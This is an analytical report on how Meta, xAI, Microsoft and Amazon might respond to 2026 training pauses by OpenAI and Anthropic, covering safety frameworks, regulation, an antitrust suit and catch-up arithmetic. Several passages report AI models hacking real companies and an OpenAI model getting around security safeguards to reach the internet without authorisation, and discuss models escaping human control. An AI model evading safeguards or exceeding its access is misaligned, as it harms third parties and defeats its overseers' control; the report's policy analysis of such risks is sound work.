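The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits or clear authority to make decisions, which fairly describes the frameworks at Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

At Meta, Wang is responsible for the success of the models and has the final say on whether they are safe enough to release. Zuckerberg has promised to let independent directors approve the safety criteria, which would help with this conflict of interest. Microsoft separates the roles better. Internal experts from outside the development team decide whether to involve third-party testers, and the executives responsible for AI governance approve or reject a release. To approve one, they must be satisfied that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, which leaves room for commercial judgement.

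Amazon sends a worrying test result to its chief security officer, its lawyers and the senior vice-president whose team built the model. Senior leaders then decide what to do. xAI mentions "risk owners" who monitor particular risks, but it doesn't say who could order a halt. It also refers to a standard outside audit of information security, which helps protect against theft but doesn't assess how the model behaves.

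None of the four frameworks gives an outsider the power to stop a release or a training run. Embedded evaluators might not have that power either, but they could notice if a firm ignored its own rules.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Musk and five other technology executives signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, partly makes up for the lack of outside checks. Each company agreed to monitor its models and to have an internal team and an outside auditor assess its controls, with independent directors overseeing the work. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

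On 3 December the Trump administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed deadlines for some of this, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for monitoring alignment, so that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls and "will aim to have" an independent board committee review compliance.

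A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have only a month before the target date for the board's review. The first review will probably cover the company's plans more than any evidence that they work. The reported terms also don't oblige a company to stop training if the auditor finds something wrong.

Still, the accord should make a difference at xAI, because the company's own framework doesn't require an outside safety auditor. If xAI hires a good auditor and lets it publish its findings, outsiders will learn more about the company's safety work than they can from its framework.

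According to the White House, the signatories at the December meeting were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Six executives had also signed in September, so Microsoft and Amazon evidently did not join. It isn't clear why. Amazon's absence is a little surprising, because less than two weeks before the signing it had said it wanted to work out protections in partnership with government. Nadella had objected to control by "a handful of entities" and may have seen the accord as an example, but that is only a guess. Either company could still hire its own auditor outside the accord.

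### Europe's code and the laws that could force a stop

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

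xAI took its list of risks from the safety chapter, and its rule about acceptable risk closely follows the chapter as well. By signing the code, Microsoft and Amazon also agreed to continue developing a model covered by that chapter only if they judge its risks acceptable. Amazon therefore accepted a condition in Europe that is missing from its own published framework. As with xAI, how much this restrains Amazon depends on what it considers acceptable.

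Meta still has to obey the AI Act, which lets the European Commission order a company to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Such an order could stop a release there, but the company could continue training the same model in the United States.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a safety framework and keep it up to date, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the previous version, states that it complies with this law. A California State Assembly analysis describes the law as much narrower than SB 1047, the vetoed bill that Musk supported, and its approach as "very light-touch". The law relies on transparency and doesn't set a level of danger at which every developer must stop.

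SB 53 makes a large developer's own promises enforceable, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. If Microsoft identified a risk that it couldn't mitigate and kept training, California could try to fine it. Amazon could keep training in the same situation without breaking its published framework, because it never promised to stop. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. The fine is also tiny compared with the $220 billion that Amazon expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. And a company can change its promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

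The US government acted far more forcefully in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. It could presumably do the same to a model from Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon. But those controls restricted who could use a finished model. No regulator has a clear power to halt a training run under the controls, SB 53 or the AI Act, so a government that wanted to enforce a training pause would probably need a new law.

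## What did the four firms do while the leading labs slowed down?

None of the four firms has a written rule requiring it to stop because a rival has stopped. Their conduct in the second half of 2026 is a better guide to what they would do, because OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back in those months. That guide is limited, though, because both labs held back only briefly and kept releasing models.

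In an earlier test of slowing down, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and kept its lead. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post. But on 9 July Musk, a competitor who also rents computing power to Anthropic, wrote that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). So in his opinion, four months had not been enough for anyone to catch up. Anthropic could still use Mythos internally during that time, though, and a halt to training might have gone differently.

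### The record from July to December

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 10 August | OpenAI and then Anthropic disclose that their models hacked other organisations | Meta discloses a hack by one of its own models and launches Muse Spark 1.2, both on 5 August; it releases Muse Glimmer on 10 August |
| 12 to 17 September | Amodei calls for pacing | Musk agrees, Nadella welcomes pacing, Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown, and Amazon asks for testing and safeguards |
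| September | OpenAI delays training its most powerful models | Musk says on 24 September that SpaceX will "keep accelerating" |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Musk and Zuckerberg sign the White House accord on 29 September; Meta releases Muse Wonder on 12 October and Muse Spark Open on 15 October |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors it is delaying a training run | Meta launches Muse Ember on 9 November |
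| 30 November | Anthropic announces the delay publicly, and OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Suleyman calls for slower development the same day; Meta and SpaceX agree deadlines under the accord on 3 December |

Meta launched at least six AI products between 5 August and 9 November, and never went more than 34 days without a launch. Any pause by a rival in that period would therefore have been followed by a Meta launch within five weeks, so the timing in the right-hand column doesn't show that Meta was launching products in response to its rivals' slowdowns.

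The labs that were slowing down also kept launching products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the same day as Muse Ember, as techtrenches.dev points out. If a lab can delay its next training run without interrupting its releases, a follower's releases are weak evidence of whether it is slowing down or speeding up.

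Microsoft's MAI models and Amazon's Nova models are an even poorer guide because both companies also sell the leading labs' models. Either company could gain or lose from a rival's pause without changing its own release schedule.

### Meta after its model hacked another company

Meta blamed its August incident on a "misconfiguration" that gave its Muse model internet access. The incident resembled several others that year. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini, also during a cybersecurity test, guessed a password at one company and found passwords and credentials in a public repository at two others.

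A misconfiguration explains how the model got out, but not why it then attacked a real company. If the model had instructions to hack a practice target and couldn't tell that the company was real, the test may have been more at fault than the model, and Meta could reasonably correct the settings and carry on. If the model could tell, Meta had an alignment problem that better settings would only hide. Meta's one-word explanation doesn't establish which of these happened.

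Meta doesn't seem to have stopped training over the hack. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 on the day it disclosed the hack, Muse Glimmer five days later, and the Muse agent within five weeks. When Zuckerberg defended Meta's record in September and Wang did so in November, each cited the agent's delay as his example of restraint. If Meta had halted a training run after the hack, both would have had good reason to mention it.

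The agent's delay had probably begun by early June, in which case the hack can't have been the original reason for it either. The hack may have made the delay longer, which would be a real response to the incident, but the delay applied to one consumer product and not to Meta's work on new models.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI went further and delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said this pause in training and evaluation came at a "real competitive cost", but gives no figure.

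The gap in OpenAI's products was brief. On 4 December, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI had moved past the halted GPT-6.1 Astra within ten weeks. A rival could have gained much from the gap only if it already had a competing model almost ready.

Meta released Muse Wonder two weeks after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra. Two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model, so Meta must have started well before the halt. Meta may still have benefited from the pause without planning to, if some customers chose Wonder because OpenAI had nothing new to offer.

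Musk forecast on 24 September, less than two weeks after endorsing Amodei, that SpaceX would catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in two to three months. That timing makes the forecast better evidence of intent, but he doesn't appear to have been counting on a pause. He answered the objection that both rivals might improve in the meantime by saying that SpaceX would keep accelerating, an odd reply if he expected them to stand still. His deadline runs until 24 December, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

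Microsoft's leaders were the most encouraging in September. Suleyman said that coordination would mean companies disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). This would be useful, since labs can't agree on a pace if they don't know how far along the others are. But it is a much smaller step than slowing down, and Microsoft could take it while training as fast as before.

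### What Anthropic delayed

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a paragraph in which Amodei explained the November delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models would need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The delay of at least six weeks is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal.

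UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and is replacing outside software components with its own. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety work, and more than 100 other employees are moving. If the engineers don't go back to their old jobs in January, this transfer may slow Anthropic more than the delay does.

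There has been very little time to judge a response. If the delay lasts exactly six weeks and ends in January, Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining on or after 20 November, so the delay was at most ten days old when Amodei announced it. If the delay is longer, it could have started earlier. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

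Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon could have known about Anthropic's delay five weeks before it made headlines. In the risk section of its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month", according to techtrenches.dev.

The blog's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original start date, won't see pretraining begin, and can't decide when the safety work is good enough. The blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so accepts that Anthropic moved something. That seems right, and the delay is probably real, but a rival deciding whether to match it has to take Anthropic's word for its length.

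The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares is also weak evidence for telling a competitor's board that investors reward caution, because some of the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes on the day of the announcement, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

### A speed limit that the four firms would share

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period. During the 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. UA.News reports that he wants the law to start with a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

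As a made-up example, suppose a lab trains a new model every 120 days, its previous model doubles the speed of its research, and the new one triples it. Without a wait, the lab gets 360 days' worth of ordinary research out of each cycle. Under the voluntary rule, it would use the previous model for 14 more days and lose 14 of those 360, or about 4%. The legal version's wait of 60 to 90 days would lose it between 17% and 25%. Any of the four could therefore copy the voluntary rule with little loss, but a lab would be reluctant to follow the legal version alone.

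The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for a federal law. Another would require companies to assess a model's risks before each training run and before internal use, as well as before release. This would be a real change for Amazon, whose own framework largely doesn't cover internal use. Amodei would also require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with a power to ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

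The last principle is pacing AI development. A law could cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety, as quoted by WPXI. Amodei prefers the second option and would let a regulator set the thresholds. Trailing firms could then keep training until they reached a threshold, so they would catch up with the leaders while the leaders worked on safety. They might not catch up under a cap on computing power.

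In the second essay, Amodei says he thinks other companies can improve their safety practices before Congress acts, through what he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do so. He admits that leading the field makes this work better but also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces its rivals to race on capabilities as well as safety, and that the safety standards at the top are still far too low.

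If the theory is right, the four firms should start to copy Anthropic's waiting period or its delays, though not within days, because pressure from job candidates builds over months. But candidates put pressure only on companies they might otherwise join, so the pressure should work best on firms that compete with Anthropic for safety-minded researchers.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

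Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, published the company's own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing.

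They propose a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or whether people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. The limits could rise as safety methods got better and people became more capable. They didn't announce a pause of their own with the proposal.

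OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own results over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

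OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. The labs could fix this by agreeing on the same text and the same way of counting. A harder problem is that OpenAI measures its base models, before the later training that teaches them to reason or use tools. A company could make a model much more dangerous at that stage without improving its perplexity. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and would probably have to rely mostly on those.

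Altman and Brockman also complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They say the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. So far the proposal is an invitation to the rest of the industry, and UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

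### Who replied

Suleyman came closest to accepting. In an interview with Axios on 30 November, the same day as both announcements, he said that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). A Russian report of the interview, PRIME's *Глава Microsoft призвал прекратить разработку систем ИИ* (2026), reports that he said this about systems that developers can't keep under control. The difference matters for Microsoft because Suleyman thinks developers can control a system by containing it before they have aligned it. If he meant the stricter English wording literally, containing a system wouldn't be enough to justify building it.

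He may not have been replying to Amodei. He had already expressed alarm after the Anthropic mathematician's claim about the Riemann Hypothesis, calling safety and alignment "the only thing that matters", according to TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*. In the reported parts of both statements, he doesn't name any model whose training Microsoft will delay or slow as a result.

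Lotz quotes nobody from the four firms in her report on the two announcements. This is weak evidence about Zuckerberg, Musk, Nadella and Jassy, because she wrote it that day and any of them may have commented elsewhere. Even silence would be hard to interpret. For example, Zuckerberg had already rejected a coordinated slowdown, and a lab that delays its own model for its own reasons is doing what he recommends.

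The four firms did work with the leading labs that week, but on other things. Meta and SpaceX met the White House task force with OpenAI, Anthropic and the other signatories of the accord on 3 December, and agreed dates for appointing auditors. Mowshowitz reports that Amazon and Microsoft joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others in a statement urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break, after recent advances in breaking codes. So all four can coordinate quickly with rivals when the task is specific and doesn't require them to hold back a model.

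### Embedded evaluators

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had announced that it would allow them in at least some form. Lotz and WPXI reported no similar steps by Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon in their coverage of the November essays, but neither was writing about evaluators at those firms.

The firms' own promises fall short of admitting embedded evaluators. Nadella welcomed the idea in September but did not offer to admit any. Meta invites outside testers into areas it chooses, and both Meta and xAI have agreed under the accord to hire an auditor by 31 December. But an auditor who visits occasionally would not see a training run start early.

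### Signs that a firm was filling the gap

A firm that wanted to exploit a pause might start a training run early, take over computing power that the pausing lab no longer needed, or tell customers to switch because the lab had stopped. Any of these would be better evidence of this than a product launch. WPXI and Lotz report none of them, but both articles appeared on the day of Anthropic's announcement, and outsiders wouldn't see some of these moves.

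Spending plans are visible, but they change too slowly to show how the firms responded to the slowdown. Amazon's plan for 2026 grew by 10% between April and October, from about $200 billion to $220 billion, and Jassy attributed the increase to customer demand. Amazon has a two-year lead time, so a data centre begun because of OpenAI's September pause would open in the autumn of 2028. A sudden rise in Amazon's server orders would be a more useful warning.

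Zuckerberg decided on Meta's largest commitment, $100 billion to $200 billion, at the end of 2025, before any of these slowdowns. That sum may cover several years, so it isn't safely comparable with Amazon's annual figure. The commitment suggests that Meta would have been building heavily in late 2026 whatever its rivals did.

SpaceX has the most direct way to take computing power from a pausing lab, because it rents capacity to Anthropic. But Musk couldn't have used the contract to exploit a six-week delay, because either company must give 90 days' notice to end it. Notice given on 30 November would have taken effect on 28 February, well after Anthropic expects to resume. With a six-month delay, Musk could choose to give up the rent and take the machines back while Anthropic was still paused.

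Winning over customers would also have been difficult, because Anthropic delayed a model they didn't expect to be able to use for months and kept selling its existing products. OpenAI's halt to GPT-6.1 Astra gave competitors a better opportunity. Meta had Wonder to sell during that time, but the timing alone doesn't show that it used the halt to win sales.

Starting a training run earlier than planned would be the most worrying sign and the hardest to detect. Companies rarely publish their planned start dates, so outsiders couldn't tell that one had moved. The critic's objection to Anthropic's delay therefore applies equally to its rivals. If Meta or xAI had started training its next model in November, a month ahead of schedule, only its own staff and any evaluators it had let in would know.

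## What would lead each firm to join a pause, and what would lead it to fill the gap?

Whether a firm can benefit from a rival's pause depends on how far behind it starts and how fast it moves. If it starts L months behind the leader and gains r months of progress each month the leader pauses, the leader's remaining lead after T months is L − rT.

If the leader is six months ahead and the follower works at the leader's normal speed (L = 6 and r = 1), a six-week pause by the leader cuts its lead to about four and a half months. The follower catches up once the pause has lasted T = L/r, which here is six months.

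Nobody seems to have published a value of r for Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon, though the value matters a good deal. This table shows the leader's remaining lead in months, starting from six. A negative number means the follower has overtaken the leader.

| Length of the pause | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Three months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Six months | 2.4 | 0 | −1.5 |
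| A year | −1.2 | −6 | −9 |

A follower's r may fall during a pause because followers learn from the leader's releases. They train on its models' output, copy features that customers like, and see what is achievable. If 0.4 of a follower's monthly progress comes from this and the releases stop, its r drops from 1 to 0.6, and after a year it is only about a month ahead of the leader. But when Anthropic delayed a training run in November, it kept releasing models, so its rivals had as much to learn from as before. A follower that sped up by taking on the leader's customers, staff or rented computers might have an r of 1.25.

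A follower's r also depends on how fast the leader was moving before it stopped. Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A rival still working at last year's speed would gain only half a month of Anthropic's progress each month, so a year's halt would let it close a six-month lead but not overtake. Anthropic would still have lost a large advantage, because without the halt its lead would have grown to twelve months.

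Six months may overstate the lead, though, since the leading American companies are often closer together than that. With r = 1, six weeks uses up nearly half of a three-month lead.

### Could the followers really catch up?

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* reports that David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, spent the day of Amodei's first essay promoting the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up (Berkowitz, 2026). He had China in mind, but the argument applies to any trailing developer that doesn't pause.

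The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a much lower opinion of at least one follower. He writes in *AI #196* that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute", meaning that it should rent its computers to better labs. This is advice, not a forecast, but it suggests that he doesn't expect xAI to take the lead soon. Alberto's view that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate also suggests that xAI is not about to overtake them.

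Meta's record in 2026 is the best evidence that it could overtake a lab that paused. Six months after its first Muse model, Meta had one within two points of the top score on the Artificial Analysis index. Some of that progress may have come from studying the models that leading labs released during that time, so it doesn't prove that Meta could have kept advancing without them. Still, a lab that planned a long pause on the assumption that nobody could overtake it would be taking a large risk.

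### What each firm would gain or lose

Meta has the simplest reason to fill the gap. It has no large stake in a leading lab, and it sells Muse Wonder to developers who might otherwise pay Anthropic or OpenAI. If either lab stopped releasing models, Meta could win those customers and would lose nothing.

Meta could also afford to pause its own AI development. Advertising pays for the company, and its existing models could keep choosing advertisements and answering questions. A general pause would threaten a smaller share of Meta's current income than of Anthropic's. But it would put at risk the return on Meta's AI spending and the company's position, which Zuckerberg fears losing more than the money. So the obstacle is mostly how much Zuckerberg believes superintelligence is worth.

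xAI competes with Anthropic and also rents computers to it, for $1.25 billion a month. If a six-month pause led Anthropic to rent a tenth less, SpaceX would lose $750 million, which Musk would probably regard as a cheap price for overtaking his tenant. If he took Mowshowitz's advice and stopped training Grok, his interest would reverse. SpaceX would then want every lab to train as fast as it could, and it would have no model of its own with which to fill a gap.

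Microsoft and Amazon have a more complicated problem because each owns shares in a leading lab, sells its models and competes with it. The shares matter most if investors dislike a pause. For example, a company that owns a tenth of a lab worth $1 trillion would lose $10 billion on paper if a pause cut the lab's value by 10%. But investors may not react that way. Anthropic's shares rose the day it announced its delay, so Amazon's stake presumably gained value.

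If a lab paused training, its cloud partner would keep earning money from the lab's existing models, but both would lose sales if the lab withheld a finished model. A lab that stops training may also give back some computers, but Amazon can't meet the demand it already has, so other customers would take them. A pause of a few weeks would therefore cost Amazon very little. It would lose a significant amount only if a slowdown lasted long enough to reduce demand across the industry.

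Amazon could even fill the gap without training anything itself, by renting the computers freed by a pause to a developer that hadn't paused. This would be hard for outsiders to detect, and Amazon's safety framework doesn't cover it.

Microsoft has more reason to push its own models, MAI. If OpenAI had nothing new to offer, Azure's customers would look for something else, and Microsoft would like them to choose MAI. Each customer who switched would slightly reduce the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, but Microsoft keeps all the profit from MAI and only part of the profit from OpenAI's models. It gains when a customer changes models and stays on Azure, but loses if the customer goes to Anthropic or Google through another company's cloud.

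### The antitrust suit

Even a firm that wanted to join a pause might hesitate to agree on one with its rivals, for fear of being sued. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

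The plaintiffs say the companies did most of their coordinating on 12 September, when Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, each endorsed the essay within hours. They also cite the July letter in which AI employees mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their main legal point, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

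An agreement to slow down looks hard to prove. American antitrust law punishes agreements, but it generally leaves rivals free to reach similar decisions separately. Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through", which would be odd if the firms had already made a deal. Musk said twelve days after his endorsement that SpaceX would keep accelerating, which would have publicly broken any agreement he had made to slow down.

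The case has not gone far. xAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move the dispute from court to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let xAI split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision doesn't settle whether anybody broke the law.

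Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are not defendants, although Microsoft's Nadella welcomed pacing the day after Musk did. A cautious lawyer at any of the three would notice that companies whose leaders publicly said yes to it were sued. Signing an agreement would increase the risk, because the plaintiffs would then have an actual agreement to show the court.

But the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The waiver Amodei wants would cover only "certain kinds of safety conversations". That might not be enough, because the plaintiffs object to the slowdown those conversations would produce.

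### Trump, China and the shareholders

Companies would be safer with the government behind them, but President Trump has rejected pacing. Two days after the essay, he called Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang thanked him for "seeing through" the warnings about AI, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Nvidia sells most of the chips the AI industry uses, and Huang advises Trump informally.

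Trump's administration intervenes in AI when it sees a particular danger, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. It also lets companies submit new models for government review up to 30 days before release, though it hasn't published which models are eligible or how the review works. It had drafted an executive order to set up a regulator run jointly with the industry. The draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the White House did any more.

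The White House wants the companies to agree first, but the plaintiffs in California say that some agreements are illegal unless the government makes the rules. Agreeing on how to test a model probably carries little legal risk. A pause requires the companies to agree on how fast to build the next model, which is riskier.

China is the usual reason for refusing to pause. Amodei accepts part of this argument, writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over Chinese ones. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, estimates that lead at generally six to twelve months. If Chinese developers move at the normal American speed, American companies could stop advancing for six to twelve months before China caught up, which is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. If a chip shortage held Chinese developers to half that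 speed, the lead would last twelve to twenty-four months.

That calculation is why he asks for both slower development and tighter chip controls. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

This calculation also makes China a poor reason to refuse a short pause. Zuckerberg worries about a delay of even a month, but by Amodei's estimate that would still leave a lead of at least five months over China. Domestic rivals are a more immediate problem for the leading labs. If Meta or xAI is three months behind and keeps going while they pause, it will overtake them well before China does.

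Shareholders seem to be a weaker obstacle than one might expect, at least to a short delay. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, techtrenches.dev reports. Investors had access to that warning when they put $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, into the largest share offering in history.

Altman seems less comfortable with public investors. He said in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon already have public shareholders, so they can't choose to stay private. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggests in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people might come to judge AI companies the way they judge airlines,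 by whether the planes arrive on time and don't crash. If investors judged them that way, a board could defend a delay fairly easily. But investors have had little chance to show whether they would accept a long delay.

### A standards body without the four firms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a common standards body before Amodei's essay appeared. The idea came from an essay Hassabis published in July. He wanted an American organisation, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, to test advanced models before release, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

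The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that when the executive order stalled, the three labs decided to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said what powers it would have to enforce its standards.

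No report of the plan mentions an invitation to Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and as of September the labs hadn't settled the membership rules. Microsoft's absence is a little surprising, because it founded the Frontier Model Forum with the same three labs. 李 writes that the founders didn't expect to assess Meta in the first round but might once its models were capable enough. Meta released Muse Wonder less than three weeks later, so it may well qualify by the time the body opens.

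Zuckerberg probably wouldn't welcome an invitation. He reportedly advised Trump against Hassabis's idea in a phone call that summer. This goes further than his public position that labs don't need to coordinate, since he was also trying to stop the government from helping others coordinate.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The labs could answer both him and Nadella, who complained about "a handful of entities", by inviting more companies to join. That would make the rules more legitimate, but it could also make an agreement on speed legally riskier, because the companies in it would control more of the market.

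The planned body would deal with tests, incidents and auditors but have no authority over how fast companies build, so Microsoft or Amazon could readily join and keep training. It might still make a later pause easier, because companies that want to check one another's promises will need auditors they all trust.

### Four kinds of pause

Each firm's interests, and therefore its most likely response, depend on the kind of pause. The confidence in brackets reflects how well the leader's statements, the firm's conduct and its commercial interest agree.

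| | One lab pauses alone | The leading labs pause together | Verified industry agreement | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Keeps training (high) | Keeps training and seeks the labs' customers (high) | Probably refuses (fairly high) | Complies, after opposing it (fairly high) |
| xAI | Keeps training (high) | Tries to take the lead (fairly high) | Might join, unless it is about to lead (low) | Complies, and may support it (moderate) |
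| Microsoft | Keeps training and selling OpenAI's models (fairly high) | Keeps training MAI unless it helped to write the terms (low) | Probably joins if enough others have a say (moderate) | Complies, and probably supports it (moderate) |
| Amazon | Keeps building and selling capacity (fairly high) | Much the same (moderate) | Accepts common safeguards, unclear on speed (low) | Complies; its view of a speed limit is unknown |

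When one lab pauses alone, the labs behind it lose nothing by continuing and may gain something. They would have a reason to pause too if the lab had found a danger that applied to their own models. Jassy's reported warning in June, and what Suleyman and even Zuckerberg have written about systems that misbehave, suggest that a specific danger could persuade them. Amodei gave them no such reason in November, which left them free to treat the delay as Anthropic's own concern. A lab that wants others to join its pause should publish what worries it in enough detail for a rival to test for the same fault.

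A joint pause by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would delay the frontier more than a pause by Anthropic alone, but it would also make filling the gap more profitable. OpenAI and Google are best placed to take Anthropic's customers if it pauses alone, and Meta is the next best placed if all three stop. Microsoft and Amazon would then have no newer models from their partners to offer, and MAI would look most attractive to Nadella. The three labs could limit the incentive to fill the gap by keeping the pause shorter than their lead over the nearest follower, but they would still have made the sort of private agreement that the plaintiffs in California say already exists.

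A verified agreement across the industry would remove the commercial reason for refusing to pause, since no firm would be left to fill the gap. But getting every firm to join would be difficult. A blogger at techtrenches.dev says Anthropic promised in June to slow down if every rival did the same, and calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A simple calculation supports this doubt. If each of seven developers (three leading labs and the four firms) were 80% likely to join, and each decided independently, all seven would join only about 21% of the time.

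Companies could write a less fragile agreement, which might begin when most of them had signed and lapse if an outsider came within, say, two months of the frontier. Amazon could then keep developing its Nova models outside the agreement without causing it to fail, but Meta probably couldn't stay out without doing so.

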